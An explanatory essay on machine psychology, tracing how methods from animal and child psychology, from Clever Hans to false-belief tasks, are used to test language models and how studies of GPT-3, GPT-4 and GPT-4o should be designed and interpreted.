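# Testing AI with the methods of animal and child psychology

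## Treating a language model as an experimental participant

Machine psychology is the study of language models through psychology experiments, with the model in place of the human participant. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group at the University of Stuttgart, named the field in 2023, but psychologists had developed most of its methods much earlier, in studies of adults, children and animals. The research on animals is an especially useful precedent because an animal cannot explain how it solved a problem, and a language model's account of itself is not reliable evidence either.

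### Inferring abilities from behaviour

Comparative cognition is the experimental study of how different species learn, remember and solve problems. Its basic difficulty is that different mental processes can produce the same behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* gives the example of crows that drop nuts onto roads and come back for the cracked kernels. The crows may have learned that cars crack nuts, or they may drop nuts from a height because their ancestors did so long before there were cars. Researchers might find out which by comparing how often crows drop nuts when a car is approaching and when the road is empty, but not by watching more crows. The empty road is a control condition, a version of the task that changes only the thing being studied.

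Infants pose the same difficulty. A six-month-old cannot answer questions or follow instructions, so developmental psychologists rely on where the baby looks, how long it looks, and what it reaches for.

### Clever Hans

The field's standard cautionary case is Hans, a horse in Berlin. Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching him with counting frames and letter charts, much as he might have taught a child. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot and moving his head. When asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine and then ten. He gave the factors of 28, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, worked out calendar dates and identified musical notes. Pfungst recounts in *Clever Hans* (1911) that experienced educators put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14.

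Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made simple fraud unlikely. In September 1904 thirteen people, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, signed a report on the horse. They found no tricks and no unintentional signals of any familiar kind, and they recommended a serious investigation. Much of the public took this to mean that the horse was intelligent, although the signers made no claim about whether Hans could think.

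Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, ran that investigation in the autumn. He first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In one series he showed Hans numbered cards, sometimes so that nobody else present could see the number. He mixed these trials with ordinary ones so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or unsettled horse. Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men knew each other's numbers.

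So Hans needed something from the people around him, and Pfungst next tested which sense he was using. He fitted the horse with large blinders that hid the questioner completely. Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when he could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. Pfungst counted separately 11 trials in which he could not tell whether the horse had seen around the blinders. This was wise because a third of the trials in earlier tests with smaller blinders had been doubtful, and Hans had done well in most of those. Counting them as "not seen" would have suggested that he did not need to see the questioner.

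Pfungst then found the signal by watching the questioners. After asking a question, people bent their heads and trunks slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads upward, so slightly that practised observers had missed it, and he stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Once Pfungst had learned to make the movements on purpose, he could get any answer he liked without asking a question. Hans's remarkable ability was seeing tiny movements. Pfungst declined to conclude that no animal can think, and remarked that nobody had yet suggested a suitable method for finding out.

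### Morgan's Canon

The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had already proposed a rule for such cases in the 1890s. Morgan's Canon holds that when several explanations of an animal's behaviour are plausible, psychologists should prefer the one that appeals to "lower" mental faculties over "higher" ones. It therefore favours the explanation that an animal is responding to a cue over the explanation that it is doing arithmetic.

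A standard objection to Morgan's Canon, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the philosophers Elliott Sober and Simon Fitzpatrick among others, is that an explanation can be simple in one respect and complicated in another. In chimpanzee research, for example, one hypothesis is that the animals have some theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, want and know. The rival hypothesis is that they have only learned rules about how others behave, but this requires a new rule for nearly every experiment. The Canon favors the rules because they are "lower", but it doesn't justify preferring that kind of simplicity to the simplicity of theory of mind, which explains more results with one assumption.

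Pfungst could test his two explanations directly, because they predicted different results when the questioner did not know the answer, so he did not have to rely on Morgan's Canon. Researchers who study language models would probably do better to follow his example than to rely on the Canon. It is also hard to see how the evolutionary defence of the Canon would apply to a system with no ancestors. Some philosophers argue that ancient traits are a safer guess because they are more widespread among species.

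### Hagendorff's proposal and its rewriting

In his 2023 paper, *Machine Psychology: Investigating Emergent Capabilities and Behavior in Large Language Models Using Psychological Methods*, Hagendorff criticized benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to score and rank models. Benchmarks measure skills their makers already had in mind, such as translation or factual accuracy, so most would miss emergent abilities, which nobody deliberately built into a model. To find these abilities, Hagendorff searched ten subfields of psychology, including social, moral, developmental and clinical psychology and the study of judgment and learning, for experiments that could be put to a model in words. He also set out rules for writing prompts, the texts a model receives as input.

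Hagendorff borrowed a distinction from ethnography. A "thin description" of a model refers only to its internal workings, and treats psychological vocabulary as a human habit of speech. A "thick description" uses words such as "reasoning" or "intuition" as a further layer of explanation, even if they match no particular component of the network. Hagendorff favoured thick descriptions where thin ones fail to make sense of the behaviour, and pointed out that psychologists talk about human minds in the same way without tying each term to a set of neurons. That is a fair point, but thick descriptions are easy to produce, including false ones that fit the behaviour well. Von Osten produced one when he explained Hans's failures by saying that the horse lost respect for a questioner who did not know the answer, and gave wrong answers out of mischief.

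The idea caught on. Hagendorff assembled a team to rewrite the paper, according to *New Publication* (2024), a notice from IRIS3D, the Stuttgart unit where he works. The new version, *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), has eight authors, several of them at Google DeepMind. It concentrates on heuristics and biases, social interaction, the psychology of language, and learning, down from ten areas in the 2023 paper. The first version aimed mainly to discover unknown abilities, while the rewrite puts more weight on how a model arrives at its answers, because knowing this would let researchers predict what it will do in new situations.

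The rewrite also covers inference in much more depth. It recommends starting each experiment from a hypothesis about a construct, the general ability that a test is meant to measure. The hypothesis should predict different behaviour from a model that has the construct than from one that lacks it. A success then counts as evidence for the construct only if a good control has ruled out other routes to the same behaviour. A failure is ambiguous too, because performance (what a system does on a task) can fall short of competence (the ability it has, which the task may hide). For example, people who can do arithmetic still make mistakes on easy sums. The rewrite also advises caution about giving models personality questionnaires, because the answers shift with the wording of the prompt. It keeps the advice on prompts and the case for thick descriptions, but its overall approach is much closer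 to Pfungst's.

### A worked example: intuitive errors

About a month before Hagendorff's 2023 paper, Binz and Schulz (2023), who both later joined the team of eight, had also treated a language model as an experimental participant, in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*. They gave GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, twelve well-known problems from the psychological literature. It solved six, and on the other six it made the mistakes that people usually make. Binz and Schulz had limited trust in this result, because GPT-3's training text probably included the famous problems and small changes in wording caused it to make mistakes. So they added new experiments generated by a program, including more than 13,000 choices between gambles, where GPT-3 did nearly as well as people and showed three of six classic human biases.

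The twelve problems included the three questions of the original Cognitive Reflection Test, which tempts people into a quick wrong answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people want to say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to all three questions.

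Three familiar questions are too few to support much of a conclusion, so Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) used 200 new ones in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*. Of these, 150 followed the patterns of the reflection test, and 50 were semantic illusions, which are questions that contain a false assumption. A well-known example asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although it was Noah who took them. The illusions need no mathematics, so a model would not fail them just because it was bad at arithmetic. The researchers gave the tasks to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and to 455 people. They sorted the answers into correct, intuitive but wrong, and "atypical", which covered every other wrong answer. When a model fell for an illusion, they reset it and asked about the underlying fact, and they counted the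 error as intuitive only if the model knew that fact.

On the reflection tasks the results were as follows.

| Respondent | Correct | Intuitive but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-babbage (small) | 15% | under 5% |
| GPT-3-curie (larger) | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 (the most able before ChatGPT) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| People | 38% | 55% |

The smallest models mostly gave irrelevant answers, and nearly all their correct ones came from repeating a number in the question. Larger models began to follow the questions but fell into the traps, eventually more often than people did. Later models fell into them less often. Results on the illusions were similar, with GPT-3-davinci-003 answering 18% correctly, ChatGPT-3.5 74% and ChatGPT-4 88%.

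The change in behaviour is well established for these models, but its cause is less clear. The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning before answering, which helps, but ChatGPT-4 still solved 88% of the reflection tasks when the researchers forbade this. Two solved examples in the prompt raised GPT-3-davinci-003's score on one type of task from 2% to 92%, so the newer models may have improved by seeing many similar puzzles in training. Hagendorff and colleagues think this is likely for the reflection tasks and less likely for the illusions, which vary much more. OpenAI had published too little about its training methods for outsiders to tell.

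All of these models are now several generations old, and later comparisons suggest that human-like error was never a stable trait of language models in general. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* tested several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and found that most of their wrong answers were not the ones people give. Even GPT-3.5, the model with the most human-like biases, showed them in only 21.7% of its responses. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini beat people on a test of confirmation bias in every condition except ChatGPT working in Russian, but showed signs of bias when judging how common different words are.

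### The false-belief tasks

Researchers have carried false-belief tasks over to language models more often than any other child psychology experiment. In these tasks, the participant predicts what someone with an outdated or mistaken belief will think or do. The two standard versions both come from work that Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer published in the 1980s.

In the unexpected-transfer task, a child watches a story acted out with dolls. A boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a different cupboard. Maxi comes back wanting his chocolate, and the experimenter asks where he will look for it. A child who understands that Maxi still believes what he last saw will point to the first cupboard. Three-year-olds typically point to where the chocolate really is, and most children begin to answer correctly between four and five.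 Experimenters usually also ask where the chocolate is now and where it was at the start, to make sure a wrong answer does not come from losing track of the story.

The unexpected-contents task uses a familiar container, such as a tube of Smarties. The experimenter asks a child what is inside, and the child says sweets. The experimenter then shows the child that the tube holds a pencil, closes it, and asks what a friend who has not looked inside will think it contains. Younger children tend to say "a pencil", as though everyone knew what they have just found out.

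A language model gets the same stories as text, without dolls or a tube. GPT-3 struggled with them. By 2024, Hagendorff and colleagues cited several studies in which newer models reliably answered correctly, though other researchers were already altering the stories to test whether the models would still succeed.

### Choices to make before testing

Before running any such test, a researcher has to decide which ability to test, which system to test it in, and whose results to compare with the system's. The ability needs to be narrower than "intelligence" or "reasoning", and separate from whatever else the task demands. The semantic illusions were included to separate a tendency to jump to conclusions from weakness in mathematics.

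The system being tested has to be a particular model with particular settings and instructions, because a finding about "GPT" or "AI" can hide differences between models. OpenAI described ChatGPT-3.5 as GPT-3-davinci-003 with further training for conversation, but ChatGPT-3.5 solved 59% of the reflection tasks and GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 5%.

The meaning of a score depends on the comparison group. ChatGPT-3.5's 59% on the reflection test would be a mediocre exam mark, but it is rather good compared with the 38% that people scored. Hagendorff and colleagues recruited 500 adults online, excluded 45 who admitted to using a language model or other outside help, and compared the rest with the original human study of the test, in which 41% of answers were correct. Adults would be of little use as a comparison group for a false-belief task because nearly all of them pass, so the researcher has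 to decide which ages of children to test.

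## Designing a test that can support a claim

After choosing an ability, a model and a comparison group, a researcher has to build a test whose result can support a claim. Much of the advice on this dates from 2023, when some claims about what language models understood rested on a single screenshot. That April, the developmental psychologist Michael Frank (2023) posted ground rules in a Twitter thread. He asked for several test items with several answers to each, a range of prompts, evidence that the task measures what it is meant to measure, and a control condition. After reading the replies, he added that the items should be new to the model and that researchers should vary its settings.

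To illustrate the problem, Frank said it would be very odd to stop someone in the street, ask them a computer science question about colouring graphs, and conclude from their answer what people in general can compute. In an essay later that year, *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, he argued more broadly that methods from developmental psychology can help researchers understand the representations that models use.

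Other researchers have written longer lists. Hagendorff's 2023 paper includes a table of rules for prompts. Anna Ivanova's *Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models* (2023) gives ten do's and don'ts. A follow-up article in *Nature Human Behaviour* has 14 recommendations, according to Georgia Tech (2025), where Ivanova works. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) takes five principles from research on animals and applies them to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The lists overlap a good deal, and most of their recommendations fit into six steps.

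### Justifying the measure

A claim that a model has theory of mind is about a construct, but an experiment only shows how the model did on a particular task. Frank complained that many studies never argue that their task measures the construct. That argument matters because a task can seem to require an ability when it doesn't.

Ivanova describes one such task, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed in 2012 as a test of common sense. In one item, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small, and the model has to say what is too small. Changing "small" to "large" changes the answer from the suitcase to the trophy. Grammar doesn't settle which object "it" refers to, so the task seemed to require knowledge of how objects fit into one another.

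By 2020 language models were scoring over 90%, but they could solve some of the items by word association. Levesque and colleagues had warned against such items, giving the example of a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. A model can tell that "it" is the racecar because "fast" goes with "racecar" in ordinary writing. Even so, more than 10% of the original items had this flaw. When another team wrote a much larger set of items and filtered out the associations it could detect, the models' scores fell substantially. The original challenge had less construct validity than its designers had hoped, meaning that it was a poorer measure of common sense.

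Researchers can also check a measure by looking at more than the final answer. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes an experiment in which her group gave people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles that require working out a rule for turning one coloured grid into another. The solvers had to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When they got the grid right, people gave the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70% of the time. The models' other rules were wrong or fitted the examples without using the intended concept. This evidence is imperfect because a model may not use the rule it states, but it suggests that scoring only the grids would overstate the models' grasp of the concepts more than people's.

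### Writing new items

Reusing a psychology experiment word for word is riskiest when the experiment is well known, because the model's training data probably includes it along with the answers. Hagendorff found this problem in many of the early studies. He recommends keeping the structure of a task if necessary but changing the wording, the characters, the order and the events.

Small changes to existing items are not enough. Ivanova points out that if a researcher replaces the trophy with a prize, a model may still answer by association. Writing new items in bulk is also hard. The original Winograd set had fewer than 300 items, all written by scholars, while the larger set came from online workers and included spelling mistakes and some questionable assumptions, such as that someone good at maths is likely to be a professor. Language models can write items too, but these may resemble the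 models' training text, which could make them unusually easy for a model to answer.

New items also stop being new once somebody publishes them. François Chollet, who designed the grid puzzles on which Mitchell's were based, wrote 1,000, published 800 and kept 200 back for testing. Researchers still can't check what else a model has seen if the company behind it keeps its training data secret. Ivanova therefore recommends open models for basic research on cognition. An open model also stays the same throughout an experiment, whereas a company can alter a closed one between sessions.

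### Using many items and repeated answers

Frank recommends at least dozens of items and dozens of answers. Repeated answers show how much a model's response to one question varies by chance. Different items are needed to tell whether the result depends on some peculiarity of that question, because even a hundred answers about Maxi's chocolate are evidence about only one story.

How much a model's answers vary by chance depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, a model gives its most likely answer each time. Hagendorff recommends this setting when other researchers need to reproduce the result exactly. Repeating a question then tells researchers little, so they need to vary the test questions instead.

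In animal research, the number of training items can determine which ability an experiment measures. Rane and colleagues cite a study in which pigeons had to choose the picture that matched a sample. Pigeons that trained with only 24 pictures memorized the right choices, but those that trained with up to 768 learned the general rule.

### Varying the prompt

Children can pass or fail a task depending on how the experimenter presents it, and language models are at least as sensitive to wording. Hagendorff recommends testing each task in many slightly different versions. He also warns about biases unrelated to a question's content. GPT-3, for example, tended to favour answers that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, so researchers using multiple-choice questions should shuffle the options.

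How to use the variations depends on the claim. According to Ivanova, a researcher who wants to know whether a model can do a task at all may reasonably look for the prompt that works best. To learn whether the model behaves like a person, the researcher should vary the wording for both the model and human participants and compare the effects.

Mitchell and Martha Lewis made a comparison of this sort with letter puzzles. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *pqrs* change to? GPT-3 had done well on such puzzles, so Lewis and Mitchell wrote versions with invented alphabets that swapped some letters around or used symbols instead. GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse on these versions. People did about as well as before, so the new puzzles weren't just harder for everyone.

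Prompts are easy to change, and an experiment on a language model may take only minutes, so a researcher can cheat, even unintentionally, by rewording the prompt until the desired result appears. Hagendorff suggests registering the plan in advance, but doubts that many researchers will bother for such quick experiments. He says they should at least publish their code and data.

### Adding a control condition

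Frank's example of a control for false-belief tasks uses photographs. Someone takes a picture of a scene, the scene changes, and the participant has to say what the picture shows. Like a false-belief story, this requires keeping an outdated version of events separate from the current one, but it doesn't require thinking about anyone's mind. If a model fails both tasks, its difficulty may have nothing to do with theory of mind.

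Another kind of control removes the information needed to answer. In the Winograd sentences, Yanai Elazar and colleagues deleted either the trophy and the suitcase or the whole first half, leaving only the clause about something being too small. Nobody can work out the answer from what remains, so models should do no better than chance. They did better, which meant that associations were still inflating their scores.

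Controlling for one cue can introduce another. Rane and colleagues describe a study of whether macaques can judge the number of shapes in a picture. More shapes usually cover more of the picture, so the experimenters kept the total area the same. But then pictures with more shapes had smaller ones, so a monkey could go by size instead. The experimenters used seven sets of pictures to control for such cues.

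Researchers can miss a simpler explanation for their results that others later find. Mitchell recounts a 2007 experiment in which infants watched a wooden shape with googly eyes try to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up, and another pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who help others. They had run controls for simpler explanations, such as a preference for upward movement. In 2012, however, a second team noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. When they varied which scene included the bouncing, infants tended to choose the puppet from that scene, and they split evenly when the climber bounced in both.

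Kiley Hamlin, who led the original study, replied in 2015 that the second team's scenes might have made the climber's goal unclear. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell considers this kind of argument by experiment normal in psychology and too rare in AI. This one took 17 years, longer than any language model has stayed in use.

### Removing unrelated obstacles

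Controls mainly protect against overattribution, or crediting a system with an ability it lacks. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) compares Clever Hans with image-recognition networks that rival people at naming objects but can fail when a picture is changed in ways no person would notice. These networks rely mostly on superficial features such as texture.

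Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, underattribution, when something irrelevant keeps a system's performance below its competence. Voudouris and colleagues cite research on whether dogs have object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden things. An experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container to a place the dog can't see, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to find the reward, and early researchers concluded that they lacked object permanence. Later work showed that the container distracted the dogs, and they followed it instead of the reward. Several other kinds of test now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

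Language models have had a similar problem with large numbers. Before a model receives text, software cuts it into chunks called tokens, which the model treats as single symbols. If the software cuts a number into groups of three digits starting from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, and the groups no longer correspond to millions, thousands and units. Cutting from the right gives 1, 234 and 567, which is much more convenient for addition. Voudouris and colleagues report that this change alone can greatly improve a model's arithmetic, so at least some of the errors came from how the numbers were cut.

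Unequal instructions are another obstacle. Ivanova describes a test in which GPT-2 had to choose "is" or "are" in sentences with phrases such as "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds." It failed on one especially complex kind of sentence. People did better, but they had received instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback after each answer, while GPT-2 had received only the sentences. Andrew Lampinen tested another model, Chinchilla, with and without example sentences in the prompt. The examples drastically improved its performance, raising it above the human level.

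Ivanova concludes that researchers should give people and models the same instructions, examples and feedback, or justify the difference. This also limits how much help the model should get. When a couple of solved examples greatly improve a model's score, as they did for GPT-3-davinci-003 on one type of reflection task, it is hard to say whether the model already had the ability or learned it from the examples.

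### Transitive inference in GPT-4o

Rane and colleagues applied several of these steps in one study. Their five principles are to design controls with an adversarial attitude, to vary the materials, to study the kinds of failure, to distinguish behaviour from the mechanism behind it, and to adapt the test to the participant. They tested transitive inference, the ability to conclude that A outranks C after learning that A outranks B and B outranks C. Researchers have studied this ability in young children and in animals as different as rats and wasps.

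In the first experiment, the prompt gave GPT-4o six comparisons that put seven items in order. The researchers then asked about every possible pair. Sometimes they wrote "bigger than" and sometimes ">", which should make no difference to the logic. They also used three kinds of list, which differed in whether knowledge about animals would help. The second experiment used words with no natural order and provided no comparisons, so GPT-4o had to learn from feedback. The manuscript submitted for review gives these accuracies:

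| Materials | Effect of knowing animals' sizes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in order of size | Helps | 97% |
| Random strings of characters | None | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order | Misleads | 78% |
| Unrelated words, learned from feedback | None | 40% |

The random strings are the most informative of the three lists because GPT-4o could only use what the prompt told it about them, and it did well. Its lower score on the reversed animals suggests that its knowledge of real animals interfered with its use of the prompt.

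The feedback experiment followed a design that is common in animal research. The seven words are labelled A to G here. On each training trial, GPT-4o saw two neighbouring words, chose one, and was told whether that choice was correct. A was correct against B, B against C, and so on to F against G. The 60 trials presented each of the six pairs ten times, in a mixed order. GPT-4o learned each pair within three to five trials. The test then paired words that had not appeared together, such as B and F.

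Seven words are useful because the two at the ends are too easy. A is always correct in training and G is always wrong, so a participant could choose A over any other word just because it had always been correct. Each word from B to F is correct in one pair and wrong in another, so choosing B over F requires more than a record of how often each word was correct. These five words form six pairs that did not appear in training and can be used for testing.

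GPT-4o got 40% of the test questions right, where guessing would give 50%. Rane and colleagues concluded that it had no generalizable ability to make transitive inferences. Their manuscript is inconsistent about which pairs they used. They write that they excluded the end words, but they also report pairs up to six places apart, and only the end words, A and G, are that far apart. Including the end words should have made the test easier, so it probably doesn't explain the low score.

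The conclusion still seems too strong. The feedback experiment removed the written comparisons, and with them any phrase like "bigger than" that would indicate that the six pairs formed a single order. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, point out that training on neighbouring pairs leaves the other answers ambiguous. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock doesn't beat paper. Geerts and colleagues therefore treat this kind of test as a measure of what a learner tends to assume, not of what it can do. On that reading, GPT-4o failed to assume an order that pigeons and macaques do assume, but it might have succeeded if the prompt had said that the pairs formed an order.

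The study was also small, with one model from 2024 and only ten runs of the feedback task. The manuscript reports no human participants, so the comparison with people depends on earlier experiments that used different materials.

### Later experiments on transitive inference

Geerts and colleagues' own experiments suggest a possible reason for the failure. They trained small neural networks on neighbouring pairs from a series of seven images. When the order stayed the same throughout training, the networks stored it and could judge pairs they had not seen. When the order changed every time and the networks had to get it from the input, they learned to look up the matching pair and copy its answer, which did not work for new pairs unless they included an end item. GPT-4o also had to get the order from its input, in the form of feedback, and may have done something similar. But it is far larger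 and was trained differently, and nobody examined its internal workings to check.

In the closest follow-up on newer language models, *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 22 open models and two groups of people. The models either answered from general knowledge or were given the comparisons in the prompt, so the results don't show how they would do with feedback alone. The results do help interpret GPT-4o's trouble with the reversed animals. Each model judged five kinds of real-world order, such as countries by population, giving 110 combinations of model and order. In 81 of them, models that answered immediately were more accurate when the prompt agreed with the facts than when it reversed them. Reasoning step by step improved accuracy on the reversed orders in 98 of the 110.

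People had the same difficulty when Russin and colleagues gave 99 adults statements about the weights of nine animals. Those whose statements followed a shuffled order made more mistakes than those whose statements were true, especially when the correct answer contradicted the real weights. So GPT-4o's drop from 97% to 78% is not in itself a sign that it reasons differently from people.

People and animals that have learned an order usually find it easier to compare items that are far apart in it, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. Rane and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4o on all three lists, which made the model look humanlike. But in Russin and colleagues' experiments, people who had to work from new comparisons on the screen did worse as the distance increased, and so did 15 of 18 language models. Those people's task was much closer to the one GPT-4o faced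 with the random strings, where its accuracy rose with distance. Whether GPT-4o resembled people therefore depends on which human experiment it is compared with. Testing people on the same strings would have settled the question.

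## Interpreting a pass or a failure on theory-of-mind tests

Even with a well-designed test, a researcher has to decide what a pass or a failure means. Psychologists have argued about this most over false-belief tasks, such as the story of Maxi's chocolate. The argument began in February 2023, when an AI scored surprisingly high, and researchers have been testing explanations for the score ever since.

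### Kosinski's result and his dilemma

Michal Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested nine language models on 40 new false-belief stories, 20 of each of the two standard types. Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. Kosinski then gave the model unfinished sentences, such as "She believes that the bag is full of", and recorded the probability it assigned to each next word. GPT-3.5, his name for GPT-3-davinci-003, gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. When the sentence was about what Sam would see on opening the bag, it gave "popcorn" 100%, so it had kept track of the real contents.

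Each task had three such sentences and a second version with the two items swapped. A model had to get all six answers right to solve it. GPT-3.5 solved 37 of the 40 tasks, while the smaller models solved almost none.

Kosinski also checked whether simple cues in the wording gave away the answers. The words "popcorn" and "chocolate" appeared equally often in the story, and when he shuffled the words of two stories thousands of times, GPT-3.5 rarely gave the right pattern of answers. In another check, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 predicted that John would look in the basket if Mark had moved the cat while John was out, but not if John had watched.

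Kosinski saw two ways to explain the score. He leaned towards the view that models that pass have something like theory of mind. The other possibility was that they exploit patterns in language that nobody has noticed. Psychologists would then have to ask whether children could pass in the same way, which would put decades of research in doubt.

The dilemma depends on what it means to "have" theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, point out that some researchers mean giving the same answers as people, while others mean reaching them by the same kind of computation. They imagine a robot programmed to move its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, in which a child or animal shows self-recognition by touching a mark on its own face. That result does not require us to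 conclude that the robot recognizes itself, or that the test is useless for children. Kosinski had good evidence that GPT-3.5's answers matched people's on his stories, but much weaker evidence about how it produced them.

### Ullman's eight alterations

Within weeks, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman changed a few details in two of Kosinski's stories. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reports four versions of the story about Sam. In one the bag is transparent, and in another Sam can't read. In a third, a friend she trusts has told her to ignore the label, and in the last, she filled the bag with popcorn and wrote the label herself. Sam now has no good reason to think the bag contains chocolate, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she believed it did. It gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% for the transparent bag and 87% for the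 bag she had filled.

The other four versions are about the cat. In three of them, Ullman made the containers transparent, put the cat on them instead of in them, or had Mark phone John to tell him about the move. GPT-3.5 still answered each time that John thought the cat was where he had left it. In the fourth, Ullman left the story almost unchanged but asked where Mark, who had moved the cat himself, thought it was. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to the answer that Mark thought it was still in the basket.

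The failure with Mark is the hardest to excuse, because the question requires no knowledge of glass or labels. We would expect it if GPT-3.5 had learned from many similar stories that whoever comes back looks in the wrong place. That can't be the whole explanation, though, since GPT-3.5 had distinguished between moves that John saw and moves he missed.

GPT-3.5's answers also depended on the wording and spacing of Ullman's prompts. When he tried a second prompt with the transparent bag, "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn", at 58%. An earlier version of the paper had reported "chocolate" here too. Ullman found that an extra space in the original prompt had made "chocolate" the likelier answer. This is more evidence that the model's answers were fragile, but also a reason not to read much into any single probability, including those that count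 against the model.

### How much the failures prove

Ullman concluded that GPT-3.5 probably did not have theory of mind. He expected later models to pass his altered tests, so he also made three arguments that would still apply to those models.

He argued that researchers should start from a strong presumption that a model lacks theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none. This is a good reason to distrust impressions formed in conversation, but a weaker reason to discount a test with controls and fixed scoring, because the score does not depend on how humanlike the model seems.

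He also argued that a telling failure should outweigh a high average. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. It scores over 99%, but it has probably memorized answers instead of learning to multiply. Giving the failure more weight is right if the claim is that the machine has a general method. But most adults who can multiply would also get 213 × 261 wrong if they had to answer at once without paper. A failure is telling only if the new question demands little besides the ability under test.

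Ullman answers the dilemma by arguing that a test can be valid for children without being valid for machines. Psychologists know more about children than their test scores, including that children hear far less language than a model is trained on. This seems right insofar as construct validity always depends on who is taking the test. A sum is a reasonable test of arithmetic for a schoolchild, but it was not one for Clever Hans. However, anyone who takes this view should say what evidence would count in a machine's favour, or no result could change their mind. Ullman says that people also consider the process behind a behaviour, but he does not propose a way to identify that process in a language model.

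### Kosinski's reply

In a revised version of his paper *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks. He argued that a few failures can't show how often a model fails or prove that it lacks an ability. He also suggested that GPT-3.5 might have failed with transparent containers because it did not understand transparency. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, later conceded that deliberately tricky items may test general reasoning as well as theory of mind.

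Another problem is that Ullman tested no people. He relied on earlier research showing that young children understand, for example, that someone can see into an open container. But most of his alterations turn a false-belief story into a true-belief story, in which the character is right, and Kosinski cites research on the mistakes that children aged four to six make with these. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of how well people do, and argues that researchers should compare them with what people actually do. This objection is stronger for some of Ullman's alterations than for others. People might well hesitate over what Sam believes if she can't read, but few adults would say that Mark has forgotten where he put the cat.

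Kosinski accepted that he needed true-belief stories, and in the revision each task had three as controls. In one, the character looked into the container; in another, the label was correct; in the third, somebody told the character the truth. Counting the swapped versions, a model had to give 16 correct answers to solve a task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, but GPT-3-davinci-003's score fell from about 90% to 20%.

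This fall supports Ullman's suspicion about the older model, but it is less dramatic than it looks. Kosinski attributes it to the controls, although his revised false-belief stories had already reduced the score to 60% without them. The scoring was also very strict. If mistakes were independent, a model that answered 90% of the questions correctly would get all 16 right only about 19% of the time (0.9^16). A model could therefore score 20% while getting most of the individual answers right.

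### Testing the alterations more widely

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, addressed the complaint about small numbers. They altered each of Kosinski's false-belief stories in up to four of the ways Ullman had, added true-belief versions, and tested 15 models on these and several other sets of questions. The models did worse on the altered stories. On a test of recognizing tactless remarks, even the best model scored lower than it would have by always giving the most common answer. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models had some ability, but that it was not robust and relied on shallow heuristics.

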